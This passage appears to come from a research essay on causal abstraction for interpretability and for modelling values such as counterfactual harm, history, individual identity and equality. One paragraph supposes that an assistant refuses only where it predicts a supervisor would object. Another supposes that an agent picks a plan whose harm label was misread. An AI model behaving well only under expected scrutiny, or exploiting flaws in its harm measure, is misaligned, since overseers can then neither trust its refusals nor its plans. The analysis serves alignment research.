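Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They start with a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the woman is", then imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the network. The neuron cannot affect what the model writes, so gender does not determine the verb.

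Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction in the activation space controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are", and its value is −1 for both inputs. A linear map can define a coordinate that takes its value from the gender neuron but, when changed, moves the activations equally along both directions. Copying this coordinate from the "woman" run into the "man" run raises both the gender and verb values from −1 to 1. The model then writes "the man are", as if it had a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls outputs.

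They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They also found the gender rule in an ordinary model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates.

Unlike that gender rule, their other main example is a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one, and copying it often produced the predicted answers.

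Sutter and colleagues then removed the two coordinates that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed random pairs. If the model relied on these coordinates to carry, removing them should have caused many more errors. The geometry also suggested that the model did not use them to carry, since the direction that separated the two kinds of sum was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison using real agreement between verbs and singular or plural subjects, the two directions could coincide.

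Neither check is decisive. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for a missing part, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the model wasn't using it. They also accept that Llama may encode a real carry variable nonlinearly. One could also reject swaps that produce activations the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem. This check might still miss a parasite, because the altered activations can resemble ones that the network produces for other inputs.

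### Testing for "the person is harmed"

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant has a variable for whether carrying out a request would harm someone. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, H, which is 1 if the request would cause harm, and the assistant refuses if H = 1. The base input is a request for help baking bread, and the source input is a request for help poisoning a neighbour. If the researchers copy the coordinates that represent H from the source run into the base run, the assistant should refuse to help with the bread. Suppose a simple map gives an IIA of 99% over many such pairs.

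This would be some evidence that the variable is present, but the coordinates might represent something that usually accompanies harm, such as violent language. The researchers could test this with a graphic but harmless request about surgery and a politely worded one about poison. They would also need to check whether the coordinates contain a judgement about harm or only the information needed to make one, like the two words in the entailment experiment. They can include only cases where they know the right answer, so a variable for "people would notice harm" could pass every test, just as a human simulator could. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examines the related problem that more than one interpretation may fit the same network.

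Whether the assistant uses the variable in its decisions is a separate question, because researchers may be able to control an output through coordinates that the network hardly uses, as the carry example shows. They should therefore also remove the coordinates and see whether the assistant starts to accept harmful requests. Even if it does, the result applies only to refusals, and the assistant might still ignore H when it plans a delivery route. The same refusals could also occur if the assistant used H to predict when a supervisor would object. Even if the assistant never uses H, people could still use a pulled-back utility to evaluate its plans, because this requires only a reliable way to read H from the activations.

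Success on the tested requests also doesn't show how the variable behaves elsewhere. Suppose the researchers check the reading of H on 10,000 randomly chosen plans and find no mistakes. The error rate for plans of the same kind is probably below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 mistakes in a million plans. An agent that searches a million plans for the most profitable one with H = 0 could easily choose one whose H was misread, much as the agent heating the room chose the burner. The 10,000 checks set no limit on the error rate for plans of a new kind.

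## Values about histories, harms, individuals and patterns

In the test of the AI assistant, the variable H recorded whether a request would cause harm. Most of the valued variables so far have been features of a state, such as a room's temperature or a friend's happiness, but harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a patient dies after taking a drug, the death alone doesn't show that the drug harmed them, because they might have died without it. An exact transformation can lose all the information about what would have happened otherwise.

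### Two drugs that no trial can tell apart

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug, let Y be 1 if the patient lives, and let U be a fair coin. X depends on a separate coin. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

If we set X to 0, Y equals U in both models, so the patient lives with probability ½. If we set X to 1, Y equals U in the first model and 1 − U in the second, so the patient again lives with probability ½ in both. If nobody intervenes, all four combinations of X and Y have probability ¼ in both models. Setting Y has no effect on X in either model. The two models therefore have the same interventional distributions, and the map that leaves all states and interventions unchanged is an exact transformation in both directions.

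Yet in the first model the drug never makes a difference, while in the second it saves every patient with U = 0 and kills every patient with U = 1. Someone who objects to killing half the patients to save the other half can't express that objection with a utility function on X and Y, because each treatment policy gives the same probabilities in both models.

This pair fails Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions. If U is certain to be 0, the drug changes the outcome in the second model but not in the first, so neither model is a uniform transformation of the other. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses a similar case-by-case condition called "pointwise counterfactual consistency".

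### Counterfactual abstraction

Lorenz and Tull describe a fix, counterfactual abstraction, that applies directly to questions about what would have happened. A counterfactual query is about the joint distribution of results across several copies of a model that share the same outside factors but have different interventions. With X = 0 in one copy and X = 1 in the other, the patient in the first coin model lives in both copies or dies in both, while the patient in the second model lives in exactly one. In a counterfactual abstraction, the two levels must agree on every such query about the macro-variables, so the identity map between the coin models does not qualify.

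The idea comes from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), which treats a coarse model as an abstraction only for the queries on which it agrees with the fine one. In the paper's example of a two-dose cancer drug, the coarse model correctly gives a recovery rate of about 0.85 among people who took both doses. It gives the same rate for people made to take both, but the true rate is 0.5, because the drug works only for richer people, who are more likely to complete the course. That coarse model fails at the level of interventions, whereas the coin models fail only at the level of counterfactuals. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* accordingly defines a separate abstraction error for each level.

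Experiments alone are not enough to check the counterfactual level, since nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. The modeller also needs equations for how the outside factors determine each patient's outcome. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) shows how to construct a coarse model that answers every high-level counterfactual query correctly, even when τ discards relevant details, but the construction starts from the complete low-level model.

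Such equations may not exist if some outcomes are pure chance. Pearl assumes that hidden factors always settle the outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid denies this, and regards counterfactuals as meaningless where no such factors exist. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* proposes a compromise in which the outcomes with and without the drug are independent if a model includes every cause and the outcome is still random. In the coin example, a quarter of treated patients would then die but would have lived without the drug. The same trial data are therefore consistent with a share of 0, ¼ or ½.

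### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The average is over what would have happened under the default action, given what did happen. In the main example, half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but the treatments affect different people.

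| | Lives either way | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a utility of 1 for survival, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Causal feature learning would put the two treatments in one group because they have the same effect on survival. The survival rates alone are consistent with either treatment killing from 0% to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

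Richens and his coauthors propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 0.7. Counterfactual abstraction preserves these values if the utility depends only on macro-variables and the default action has a high-level counterpart. The calculation requires only the joint distribution of the actual and default outcomes.

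A simpler remedy would be to give deaths after treatment 2 a lower utility than other deaths, but this works only until the treatments change. Suppose a new formula makes treatment 1 cure 80% and kill 20%, while treatment 2 now cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. The survival rates stay the same, so the agent still avoids treatment 2 and chooses treatment 1, which now kills some patients. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how outcomes come about.

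They also use a model fitted to trial data to study doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A lower dose reduces the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's equations as well as the trial data.

### When a coarse model hides the actual cause

Comparing what happened with a default outcome gives odd results if something else would have caused the same damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack still seems to have harmed him, even though he would have died anyway.

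They use a definition of actual cause that lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change the supposed cause. Let H be 1 if he has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. Let S be 1 if the heart attack kills him and K be 1 if the cannonball does, so S = H, and K is 1 only if C = 1 and S = 0. He is dead, D = 1, if either S or K is 1. The cannonball didn't kill him, so we hold K at 0. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack is a cause of his death.

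Dropping S and K leaves a coarse model with the single equation D = H or C. This model agrees with the fine model about every intervention and every counterfactual involving H, C and D, but the heart attack and the cannonball now play identical roles. The only other possible cause we can hold fixed is C, which is 1, so Batman dies with or without the heart attack. The definition therefore no longer counts the heart attack by itself as a cause. So even a perfect counterfactual abstraction can change a judgement about harm if it removes the steps between cause and effect. Restoring S and K fixes this, but requires about one variable for each way the damage could occur.

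On this account, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than a default utility, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. Batman doesn't harm his friend Robin by deciding not to give him golf clubs, but a customer in the United States may harm a waiter by leaving no tip. The two cases can have the same causal structure and the same utilities, so an agent has to learn the defaults separately.

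Beckers and colleagues prefer a default utility to a default action because a doctor who follows the guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Under the default-action definition, the doctor does no harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default-utility definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and takes too much computation for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), covers degrees of harm.

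### How a state came about

Suppose you promised to water a neighbour's plants, and the plants are alive when the neighbour returns. You may have watered them, or you may have forgotten and rain kept them alive. A coarse model that records only the promise and the state of the plants merges these two histories. Adding a binary variable for whether you watered the plants separates the histories. Twenty such promises need twenty such variables, however many days pass, so this fix adds little to the model.

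An original painting raises a harder problem because a perfect copy could match it molecule for molecule. No function of the paintings' present physical states determines which one the artist painted, so the low-level model must include the past, or at least a variable for each painting's origin that stays with the canvas if somebody swaps the two. That is again only one variable per object, but a method that keeps only differences with effects would discard it, since a painting's origin doesn't affect what a viewer sees.

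A relational causal model can help with both cases. It applies one rule, such as "a painting keeps its origin when someone moves it", to every object of the same kind. This shortens the equations, but the model must still store an origin for each painting.

### Duties tied to who acts

Suppose you can tell one lie that will prevent two other people from lying. If you want as few lies as possible, you should tell it. If you think you have a duty not to lie, you may refuse, even though the total will be higher. A coarse model that records only the total number of lies can't represent this duty, but one with separate variables for your lies and everyone else's can. A model of a whole community would need a separate lie count and utility function for each person. A relational model could state the shared rule once, as "each person avoids their own lies".

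Standard interventions create a further difficulty because they don't specify who makes the change. Setting "your letter contains a falsehood" to 1 could represent your decision to lie or a forger's change to your letter. To distinguish these cases, the model needs variables for people's decisions as well as for the results, and it must represent each person's actions only as interventions on that person's own decisions.

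In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice may mind losing money because of her AI assistant more than losing it because of the market. The assistant can multiply her risky investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because it treats the market's fluctuations as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, can choose that trade.

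### Attachment to a particular individual

A child whose dog has died may not want another dog, even one with the same looks and temperament. Many coarse models save space by treating similar individuals as interchangeable, but an agent with values like this can't do that.

For 100 people who are each happy or unhappy, a full description has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If only the number of happy people matters, 101 states are enough. Someone who cares especially about three friends needs their individual states and a count for the other 97 people, which makes 8 × 98 = 784 states. The model stays small when it names a few individuals, but naming all 100 removes all the compression. A relational model can use the same equations for everyone even if the utility function treats three people differently.

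The abstraction map must also track each individual through time. Molecules aren't labeled by the person they belong to, and a body gradually replaces many of them, so the map must use the individual's history. If a machine could make an exact duplicate of a person, the duplicate would be psychologically similar to the original without being bodily continuous with them, much as a heartbeat can now continue without brain function. Extra variables could record both facts but couldn't determine which one makes someone the same friend.

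### Equality and other patterns

Equality is a property of a whole population, so one person's income can't show how equal the distribution is. Total income can't show it either, but the total together with a measure of spread, such as the variance, may be enough. The coarse model can then use two numbers in place of a million incomes.

The right measure depends on what people value. Three people with incomes of 2, 2 and 8 have the same total and variance as three people with 0, 6 and 6. Someone most concerned about the poorest person will prefer the first distribution, so the coarse model would also have to record the lowest income.

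A total and a variance can't be separate macro-variables in a constructive abstraction because they summarise the same incomes. They also fail the requirement in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that variables be separately settable, because a total of zero rules out any positive variance unless some incomes are negative. The modeller can combine them into one macro-variable whose values are pairs of numbers, or use a model with definitional constraints.

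Some patterns are easy to record but hard to predict. Suppose people want nobody to be poorer than all their friends. One binary variable could record whether this holds. But to predict how a pay rise would affect it, the agent may need everyone's income and friendships, and 100 people have 4,950 possible friendships. A relational model can express the pattern in one line, but it still has to represent all these relationships.

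### When the number of people varies

A standard causal model has a fixed list of variables, but actions can affect how many people will ever live. The modeller can set a maximum population and give every possible person two variables, one for whether they exist and one for their welfare. Most of these variables may never be needed, and the welfare of someone who doesn't exist has no obvious value.

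For some theories of value, the coarse model can be much smaller. Ten people with a welfare of 5 each have a higher average welfare than twenty people with a welfare of 3 each, but a lower total, 50 against 60. A model that records the number of people and their total welfare is enough to rank populations by either measure.

Views about harm to particular people need a model that distinguishes individuals. Suppose one policy leads to the birth of a child with a welfare of 3, and the default policy leads to the birth of a different child with a welfare of 7. If the modeller uses the same variable for "the child" under both policies, the formula gives a harm of 4. If each child has their own variable, the formula has to compare a welfare of 3 with never existing. The modeller therefore decides a disputed moral question by choosing the variables, before the agent calculates any harm.

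Computer scientists developed open-universe models, in which the number of objects can vary, for problems such as tracking an unknown number of aircraft. These models would remove the need for a fixed maximum, and a relational rule could cover each new person. But the modeller would still have to decide who counts as the same person under different policies and what value to give to never existing. The definitions of abstraction would also need extending, because they compare models with fixed lists of variables.

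### Rewriting values as functions of whole histories

One could reply that all these values become ordinary utility functions if a state includes the entire history of the world. Whether a promise was kept, where a painting came from and who told a lie are all facts about histories, so a function of histories can assign them any utility.

The reply is correct about harm, provided that a history includes the outside factors and the agent has the equations to work out the alternative outcome. In the two coin models, "the patient took the drug and died" describes the same visible history, but only in the second model would the patient have lived without the drug.

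But rewriting a value in this way doesn't make it easier to abstract. Twenty two-valued variables, recorded daily for a year, have 2⁷³⁰⁰ possible histories. If no two of them have the same utility, the coarse model must be as detailed as the fine one. The proof that expected utilities match still holds, but the agent saves no work by using the coarse model.

Most values about the past are less demanding because the agent can keep a short summary and update it as events happen. To know whether it has kept ten promises, it needs ten two-valued variables, however long the history becomes. Other values allow much less compression. If the agent wants no day to repeat an earlier one, in a world with 100 kinds of day, it must remember which kinds have occurred, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. The summary must also support predictions, so the agent must test whether its actions have the same effects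 after two histories with the same summary.
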